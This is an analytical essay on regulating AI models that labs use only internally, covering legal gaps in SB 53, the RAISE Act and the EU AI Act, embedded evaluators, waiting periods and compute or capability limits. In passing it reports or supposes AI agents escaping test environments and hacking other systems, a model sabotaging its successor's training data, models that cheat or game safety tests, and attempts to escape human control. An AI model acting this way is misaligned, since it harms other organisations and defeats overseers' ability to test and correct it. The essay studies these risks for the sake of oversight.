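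The table shows who could compel a lab to cooperate in four situations, and who could examine the model.

| Situation | Who could compel the lab | Who could examine the model |
|---|---|---|
| An American lab sells a model only abroad | Washington and the buyers' governments | Evaluators in any country where it is on sale |
| An American lab trains a model in the Gulf for its own use | Washington, if Congress passed such a law, and the host government to some extent | The lab and anyone it invites |
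| An American lab keeps a model out of Europe | Washington, but hardly the EU | Evaluators in countries where it is on sale |
| A Chinese lab publishes a model's weights | Beijing | Anyone with enough hardware, once the weights are out |

The gap between legal power and technical skill is widest when a lab trains and uses a model in a foreign data center. The host government can enter the building or cut off the electricity, but it may have nobody who can assess a frontier model, and it won't want to drive away a valuable tenant. CAISI and its British counterpart have the skills to assess the model, but they currently need the lab's consent.

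With Chinese models, outside testing may come too late to matter. According to Clark, the British institute planned to run its standard comparison of Kimi K3 with closed models only after Moonshot had published the weights. The earlier joint assessment was limited to a small selection of tests because of how Moonshot hosted the model. Evaluators could run any test they liked only once anyone could download the model, and by then no government could have withdrawn it if the results had been alarming.

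## Overseeing models that are never released

When a lab puts a model on sale, thousands of people outside the company start testing it, most without meaning to. Customers report what goes wrong, researchers run experiments, and rivals look for weaknesses. The congressional investigators who got four chatbots to plan a bombing didn't need the labs' permission. A model used only inside the company gets none of this outside testing. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026) points out that regulators can't reliably learn which models a company uses internally, what those models can do or what they are for, unless the company tells them.

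Some accidents will come to light anyway. If an internal model breaks into another company's systems, as happened to Hugging Face, the victim may notice. But a model that quietly spoils its successor's training data harms nobody outside the lab at first, so outsiders might learn of it only after the successor was in wide use.

Outsiders can learn only so much about a lab's internal models even from a public release, because the public version often differs from the one used in the lab. Companies sometimes give their researchers a "helpful-only" version that complies with any request. An internal model may also be able to change the company's code or start training runs, which no customer's chatbot can do. Gioino (2026), in *'We can't trust them completely'*, quotes the research fellows Alan Chan and Sam Manning as saying that labs have often left internal models without safeguards.

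METR's *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* (2025) had already argued that testing a model just before release comes too late. Before then, a lab's own staff might misuse the model, the model might act against their wishes, or a thief might steal its weights. METR wanted labs to test for dangerous abilities earlier and to forecast them before training. Regulators already oversee nuclear plants and new drugs this way, placing inspectors on site or obtaining trial plans long before the public is exposed to any risk.

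### What the law requires of internal use

Kwon and Casper compared California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act, the EU's AI Act and the proposed federal Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, as they stood in January 2026. They found three gaps in all four: unclear scope, occasional checks on models that change constantly, and regulators who have to rely on what companies tell them.

The two state laws have nearly identical wording on scope. Both define deploying a model as making it available to a third party, so a lab has to publish a transparency report only when it releases a model to somebody else, though other clauses cover internal use.

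| Duty | California, SB 53 | New York, RAISE Act | EU AI Act and its code of practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assess the risks of internal use | Section 22757.12(a)(10), with a review before "extensive" internal use under (a)(4) | Section 1421(a)(10) and (a)(4), in the same terms | Measure 1.2 of the code covers a model's whole life, if the act applies to the model |
| Report on internal models | Confidential summary every quarter, Section 22757.12(d) | Confidential summary every quarter, Section 1422(b)(1) | A general description of safety processes; a detailed report only when the model goes on the market |
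| Report serious incidents | Within 15 days, Section 22757.13(c)(1) | Within 72 hours, Section 1422(c)(1) | Commitment 9 of the code, even if the lab never releases the model |

Neither state defines "extensive" use, so a lab could say that a model forty researchers rely on every day is still in testing. The RAISE Act also applies only to models that a company develops, deploys or operates at least partly in New York. The federal bill has a bigger gap. It would require developers to hand over code, training data and weights on request, but its main penalty is a ban on deployment, which it defines as letting a model out of the developer's custody. A company that kept its model in house could therefore ignore the request without breaking the ban.

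The second gap exists because an internal model has no customers who need it to stay the same. Suppose a lab assesses a model in January, then fine-tunes it on the company's code every day in February. By March the model may be far more capable, although no single day's change seemed important. Both state laws let the company decide which changes are big enough to disclose. The European code requires a new report when a model's capabilities change materially, for example because it has more tools or computing power, but the company again decides whether a change is material.

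Quarterly summaries are also slow. In 2026, Anthropic's internal models were roughly two to four months of progress ahead of its public ones, so a regulator might first read about an internal model when the public already had one as good.

Kwon and Casper describe the third gap as circular. A regulator can't demand information about a company's training runs and internal models until it has established that the law applies to the company, but it needs that information to establish that the law applies. New York partly solves the problem by making large developers register before they develop or operate a frontier model there, and again every two years. The register lists companies but not their models. This gap matters less for Anthropic or OpenAI, which regulators already know about, than for a company that sells nothing.

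For the well-known labs, the harder problem is checking what they report. California and New York both ask for summaries without the underlying data, and neither has an independent way to test their accuracy. California's law, unlike New York's, requires an anonymous channel through which employees who handle critical safety risks can raise concerns, with monthly updates on the company's investigation.

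Despite their gaps, the state laws address internal use more explicitly than the other two. A federal law that replaced them could therefore reduce oversight of unreleased models even if it was stricter about released ones. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*, reports that Amodei wants any federal bill to be mainly a minimum standard, with states free to go further in most areas.

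#### The European research exemption

The AI Act may cover models that a lab uses only internally. Under Article 3(11), a company puts an AI system into service when it supplies the system for its own use. The rules for general-purpose models mention only placing a model on the market, but Recital 97 treats a model as on the market once its maker builds it into a system and puts that system into service. A lab that connects a model to its code and tools would usually be doing this. Recitals help courts interpret European laws but aren't binding by themselves, so the argument is plausible but untested.

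Article 2(6) exempts systems that a developer builds and uses solely for scientific research. Kwon and Casper read this narrowly, as covering models such as those that researchers deliberately train to misbehave so that they can study the misbehavior, but not a model that speeds up work on the company's next product. Article 2(8) exempts research, testing and development before a system goes on the market or into service. They think this second exemption ends when internal use begins.

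Some lawyers read the exemptions more broadly. They say the research exemption excludes from the act the kind of testing in which AI agents from Anthropic and OpenAI got out of their test environments and hacked other systems, The Next Web reported in *EU investigates OpenAI and Anthropic over agent hacks* (2026). After the hacks, the European Commission asked both companies how they contain and test their models, and by early December it was planning formal investigations.

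The broader reading is stronger for testing, since a model that escapes during a test has arguably not entered service. It is weaker for everyday internal use. A model that writes most of a company's code has clearly entered service, at least in the ordinary sense, and commercial model development is hard to call purely scientific. But even Kwon and Casper's reading covers internal deployment only in the EU.

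### What embedded evaluators can establish

Embedded evaluators address the third gap most directly, because they can examine a model without waiting for the company to describe it. Amodei lists them among five principles for federal legislation, and Anthropic had begun working with them by the end of November. METR's autumn assessment of Anthropic shows that such evaluators can learn a lot but may be able to share only a little of it.

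Because METR had access to internal data, its estimate of Anthropic's speed could include models the public had never seen. METR also found, as Brinsa describes, that the private version of Anthropic's August risk report was less confident than the public one, a difference no outsider could have discovered. But Lorica notes that METR couldn't freely examine Anthropic's internal systems or its unreleased models.

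Anthropic had the right to redact anything that wasn't already public. In return, METR could say whether Anthropic had redacted anything and whether any finding depended heavily on what was removed. METR could share its main conclusions freely, but not most of its best evidence. Anthropic said the redactions were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers." Some redactions were hard to describe without revealing the confidential information. METR published a table of the important evidence that it could and couldn't discuss.

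Readers know what METR concluded, how uncertain it was and roughly which kinds of evidence are missing. They can also analyze the data that Anthropic allowed METR to publish, as Brinton did when he calculated the internal-public gap from METR's chart. But they can't tell whether they would have drawn the same conclusion from the withheld evidence, which matters because so much of it was open to interpretation.

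Earlier assessments were easier to check. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* looked for risks from AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, and said that, except where noted, the companies had redacted nothing important to its conclusions. The contrast may be due to the subject, since describing how an agent might escape control needn't reveal how a lab trains its models, whereas explaining why research has sped up very likely does. If so, redaction will be heaviest on how fast capability work continues inside the labs, which is the question that matters for a deployment ceiling.

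Evaluators can still disagree with a lab in public. In May, a review by METR (2026) found that Anthropic's February report didn't adequately support its conclusion about automated research. The staff survey was particularly weak, partly because its sample was small and its questions were too coarse. METR also thought the argument left out the possibility that AI could speed up research a great deal before it could do all of it. In a later review, METR questioned Anthropic's early-warning threshold. These criticisms suggest that METR wasn't only trying to please its host.

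Giving a regulator the unredacted version would be an obvious improvement. Anthropic's stated reason for the redactions, that rivals might benefit, doesn't justify withholding evidence from officials who can keep it confidential. The draft SAFE AI Act would also give evaluators a legal right to be present, whereas METR depended on an invitation.

An outside evaluator with on-site access can count chips and read logs, but may be no better than the lab's staff at judging whether a model is trustworthy. Cotra argues that companies rarely make safety claims precise enough for an outsider to confirm or refute, and that nobody has a settled method for measuring whether a model might try to escape human control. A lab may even have unintentionally trained its models to do well on safety tests.

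### Public release before research use

Evaluators can report that work has moved inside a lab, but they don't give the lab a reason to stop. Several proposals would give labs that reason. Patel's rule of release before research use would require at least 90 days of public use before a model could help build its successor, which makes it stricter than Brinton's. Patel wants the rule to apply to the whole industry, so that everyone learns about a model's faults while there is still time to correct them in the next one.

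An example shows how this would change a lab's reasons for releasing a model. Suppose a lab has just finished a model that will be useful for a year. Using it for research would be worth 12 more than using the last public model. Selling it would bring in 3, and the downsides of release (safeguards, public anger and help to competitors) would total 5. These numbers fit a future in which, as Patel expects, labs care much more about research than about sales. A 90-day wait would remove about a quarter of the research value.

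| Choice | No rule | Patel's rule |
|---|---|---|
| Keep the model private | 12 | 0 |
| Release it | 12 + 3 − 5 = 10 | 9 + 3 − 5 = 7 |

Without the rule, the lab comes out 2 ahead by keeping the model private. With the rule, it comes out 7 ahead by releasing it, even though it loses money on the release itself.

The same pressure could lead the lab to release an unsafe model. Suppose the lab finds that users can easily get around the safeguards. Releasing the model anyway would do 20 of damage to other people and cost the lab 4 in lawsuits and lost trust. With no rule, the lab would keep the model private and the public would be safe from misuse. Under Patel's rule, releasing it immediately is still worth 7 − 4 = 3 to the lab. If better safeguards would take six months, only three months of research use would be left after the repair and the 90 days. The lab would get 3 from research and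 1.5 from sales, pay the 5, and end up with −0.5, so it would release the unsafe model instead. If the repair took only two months, the lab would fix the model first, because doing so would earn it 4.5.

Patel says that labs should take the time to build proper safeguards before release, but his rule gives them the opposite incentive when the repair is slow and they bear little of the damage. The rule would therefore need a separate safety test that models must pass before going on sale. In the example, making the lab bear more than 7 of the damage would also work, because the lab would then prefer to leave the model unused.

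Combined with such a test, the rule would largely stop labs from getting around a ceiling by using blocked models internally, so a ceiling on public deployment would act much like a limit on capability work. In the earlier investment model, a lab with internal use worth 10 would train whatever the chance of a block, since it could still use a blocked model itself. If a block also ruled out research use, the lab would expect (1 − p)(N + S) from the run, where p is the chance of a block, N is the value of internal use and S is sales. With a training cost of 10 and sales of 14, it would train only if p was below 0.58. For a lab with internal use worth 6, the break-even chance of a block would fall from 0.71 to 0.5.

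People who worry mainly about misuse will object that some models are too dangerous for the public but still useful to careful users. Patel answers that such a model is also too dangerous to build its successor. That argument is persuasive for research, but it doesn't apply to defensive work, which his rule doesn't need to restrict. Anthropic could have let Project Glasswing's partners use Mythos to find software flaws without using the model in its own research.

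The rule also needs a definition of release, because a lab might offer a model at a price nobody would pay, or sell a heavily restricted version and use the unrestricted one itself. Patel accepts some difference between the released and internal versions, since he would let released models refuse advanced AI research so that foreign labs couldn't use them to get ahead during the wait. But outsiders then couldn't test the internal version's most worrying ability, so an embedded evaluator might have to.

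Brinton concedes that his rule wouldn't slow AI enough on its own. He likes it because it is clear, leaves the labs' revenue mostly intact and would let the United States keep a lead over China. Many people who want a ceiling on public deployment would dislike it because it rewards labs for putting their strongest models on the market.

### A waiting period before internal use

Amodei's waiting period would restrict research even if a model were never released. A lab that trained a much more capable model would have to wait 60 to 90 days before using it to improve later ones, and a regulator could extend the wait. Anthropic is trying a 14-day version. According to InfoQ's *真希望谷歌把他们碾碎* (2026), a Chinese report on the American companies' plans, the trial covers only research meant to make future models more capable. Anthropic may use a model for security or alignment work as soon as it has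 established that the model is safe.

A lab under a ceiling loses a share of the value of internal use equal to the share of the year it spends waiting. If that value is 6, a 90-day wait cuts it to about 4.5 and lowers the break-even chance of a block from 0.71 to 0.61. A 14-day wait lowers the break-even chance only to 0.70. If the lab is allowed to sell the model, it may also put more effort into doing so, because sales can begin while its researchers are still waiting.

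The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) treats the gap between 14 and 60 days as a sign of pressure on labs from investors and competitors. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, is much harsher. He assumes, optimistically in his own view, that six more generations of Claude separate the start of recursive self-improvement from the most dangerous capabilities, so six 14-day waits would total 84 days.

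*A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) uses the AI Futures Project's latest model of how quickly AI might improve to estimate the effect of making researchers wait before using each new AI model. In that forecast, a 60-day wait delays superintelligence by 126 days in total, and a 14-day wait delays it by 37. The effect is small because researchers keep using the last AI model to finish its wait, which is only slightly worse than the new one. Both delays are much shorter than the extra year or two that Amodei wrote could greatly reduce the risk.

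The figures come from a single model of a process nobody has observed, but the reasoning behind them is sound. During a wait, researchers still have the previous AI model, so they lose only the new one's added benefit. A wait would therefore slow research more if each generation were a large improvement on the last, and hardly at all if labs improved their models in many small steps.

Amodei defends the wait by arguing that even 14 days stops a new model from starting work on its successor as soon as training ends, and gives people some time to study it first. This seems right, and the wait is better understood as guaranteed time for testing than as a way to slow AI by years. Anthropic has said it may lengthen the wait and will publish any change. It had recently held back the full internal deployment of one frontier model while it tested the model and improved its monitoring, so longer waits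 are evidently possible.

Anna Wang, posting as annawang (2026), in *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing*, worked out a version that an auditor could check. It goes like this:

1. During training, the lab regularly saves a copy of the model, called a checkpoint, and sends an auditor its hash, a short fingerprint of the exact weights.
2. The lab may test that checkpoint for safety, but may not use it for anything else until a fixed number of days has passed. Wang would start at 10 and perhaps rise to 90, since some problems show up only over long tasks or among many cooperating agents.
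3. Training can continue meanwhile. Wang decided against stopping it, because labs would then save fewer checkpoints for testing and would build up a stock of unused research ideas.
4. The rule covers a family of models once any checkpoint is substantially more capable than the last model to complete its wait. A minimum capability level keeps harmless models out.
5. In an emergency, such as a harmful model already on the loose, the auditor can let the lab use one named checkpoint early to deal with it.

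Wang's version is stricter than Amodei's because it blocks all internal use except safety testing. It also handles models that change a little every day. Any change to the weights produces a different hash, so the lab can't get a modest model approved in January and use that approval for a much better one in March.

However, a hash only verifies the identity of a checkpoint that the lab has filed. It can't reveal a checkpoint that the lab never filed, so the auditor would still need to see what was running on the lab's chips. Labs would also disagree with auditors about what counts as safety testing. Amodei's trial has a similar weakness, since an improvement in monitoring or reinforcement learning may make a model both safer and more capable.

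### Limits on computing power and on capability

Dean and Larsen have proposed limiting the share of its computing power that a lab may spend on capability work. This would directly stop a lab from moving chips freed by a ceiling into that work. In the earlier example, a lab with 100 units of computing power used 40 to serve customers and 60 for research. A ceiling then cut serving to 25, and the lab moved the other 15 to research. A 60% limit would keep capability work at 60 units, and the 15 spare units could go to safety research or stand idle.

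The incentive would be stronger if the limit counted only chips in use. Capability work would have to shrink to 37.5 units unless the lab found another use for the 15 spare units, and every extra unit that served customers would permit another 1.5 units of capability work. The lab would then want customers even if they paid very little. Some labs would probably give service away or count worthless jobs as service, so a limit that counted all chips would be easier to defend.

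A limit on the share of computing power that goes to research wouldn't stop research computing from growing, though. Anthropic's computing bill has been doubling about every six months, so a rule that halved research's share would set the company back by only about six months of growth. Regulators could lower the permitted share each year or limit total computing power too. Deciding what counts as capability work is harder, since work that makes models cheaper to serve also helps research. According to InfoQ, OpenAI has a central control room that tracks the model jobs in its research environment. Auditors could use such records to see at least when a large block of chips moved from one use to another.

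OpenAI's proposal would limit capability itself. On 30 November its chief executive, Sam Altman, and president, Greg Brockman, called for a limit on how far AI may exceed human ability. The limit would rise as safety methods improved, and a developer would have to show that its safeguards were good enough before crossing each threshold. Altman and Brockman argued that people might be unable to control a system far beyond their understanding even if its goals perfectly matched their own. A shared limit would also protect careful companies from having to keep up with a reckless one.

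To limit models that are never released, labs would need a common measure. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, suggests perplexity, which is lower the better a model predicts a piece of text. OpenAI's figures for the logarithm of perplexity are about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 and 0.91 for GPT-4. A model at about 0.76 began solving a series of open mathematical problems. If these are natural logarithms, the three models gave the correct next token a typical probability of 37%, 40% and 47%. Labs would agree not to go below some figure until they had, for example, a better way to monitor models than reading their written reasoning.

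Unlike a deployment ceiling, a training ceiling would remove the reward for internal work above the limit, because labs could not train models that exceeded it. Each lab would also risk less by waiting if it trusted the others to obey. The test is fairly cheap, and an embedded evaluator could run it on an unreleased model using text the lab had never seen.

Anthropic's Jared Kaplan published the company's own figures on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) and offered to collaborate, but he objected that perplexity misses much of what makes models capable, is easy to game and would push labs toward more reinforcement learning. The last objection is the most troubling, because reinforcement learning makes models better at tasks but needn't improve their prediction of ordinary text. A lab could therefore keep its perplexity at the limit while its models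 became far more capable. Employees also blamed this kind of training for models that cheat.

Pachocki presents perplexity mainly as a measure of pretraining, where he expects the next sudden jump. He thinks AI could make a cluster of basic discoveries about pretraining as early as 2027. Perplexity could be quite useful as a warning of such a jump, but it would be a poor choice as the only limit on capability, so an agreement would also need tests of what models can do.

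### Rules on companies and sales to competitors

All of these rules have to specify which models they cover. In *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (2025), Dean Ball and Ketan Ramakrishnan argue for regulating the largest developers as companies instead. The rules would apply to a lab based on, for example, how much it spends on AI research. Its duties could then cover training, security and internal use, and it would gain no legal advantage by keeping a model in house. No one would need to decide when a constantly changing model had become a new one.

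A recent dispute over thresholds supports their case. David Sacks, the former White House AI adviser, complained that a sample bill Anthropic had circulated in Congress would cover any model trained with 10^25 computing operations. He put today's frontier at about 10^27, a hundred times higher, and noted that California and New York set their thresholds at 10^26. Because the sample bill adds later training to a model's total, a start-up that slightly adjusted somebody else's open model might have to hire auditors and admit embedded evaluators. Amodei says Anthropic has never intended to burden small companies. A threshold based on a company's research spending would exempt the start-up and still cover every frontier lab.

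For unreleased models, a developer's spending is a better trigger for oversight than its revenue. SB 53's heaviest duties, including the quarterly summaries, apply to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. A company such as Safe Superintelligence, which plans to sell nothing until it has built a superintelligence, could stay below that figure while doing dangerous work. But a lab can't train a frontier model without spending heavily on computing, and its suppliers know about that spending.

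Company rules can also be vague. A general duty to manage risk is less specific than a 90-day wait, and a regulator may struggle to prove that a lab has breached that duty. Supporters can reply that the duties needn't be vague. OpenAI already requires a review before a model moves from research to use by its staff, and it held back GPT-6.1 Astra for a time because the model needed longer to meet its safety standards. A law could require every large developer to have such a review and let an outsider check it. A company rule would then determine who had to comply, and specific rules like Amodei's would set the requirements.

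A last option is to require any lab that uses a model in its own research to sell rival labs access for theirs. This would remove much of the advantage of keeping a model secret. It would also give access to outsiders who have the skill to find the model's faults and a strong incentive to report them. Rival labs are few and have security teams, so the risk of misuse would be much smaller than with a public release.

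But such sales would probably speed up the field as a whole. Other companies built more on Bell's older patents after 1956, when they could use them for free. Buyers of a frontier model would use it to make more capable ones, which is what the other rules here try to slow down. The seller might also train less if it had to share its best results, as Pindyck argued about telephone networks, although a high enough price would compensate it. Compulsory sales make most sense if the main worry is that one company will pull far ahead, but they would make things worse if the worry is the pace of research itself.
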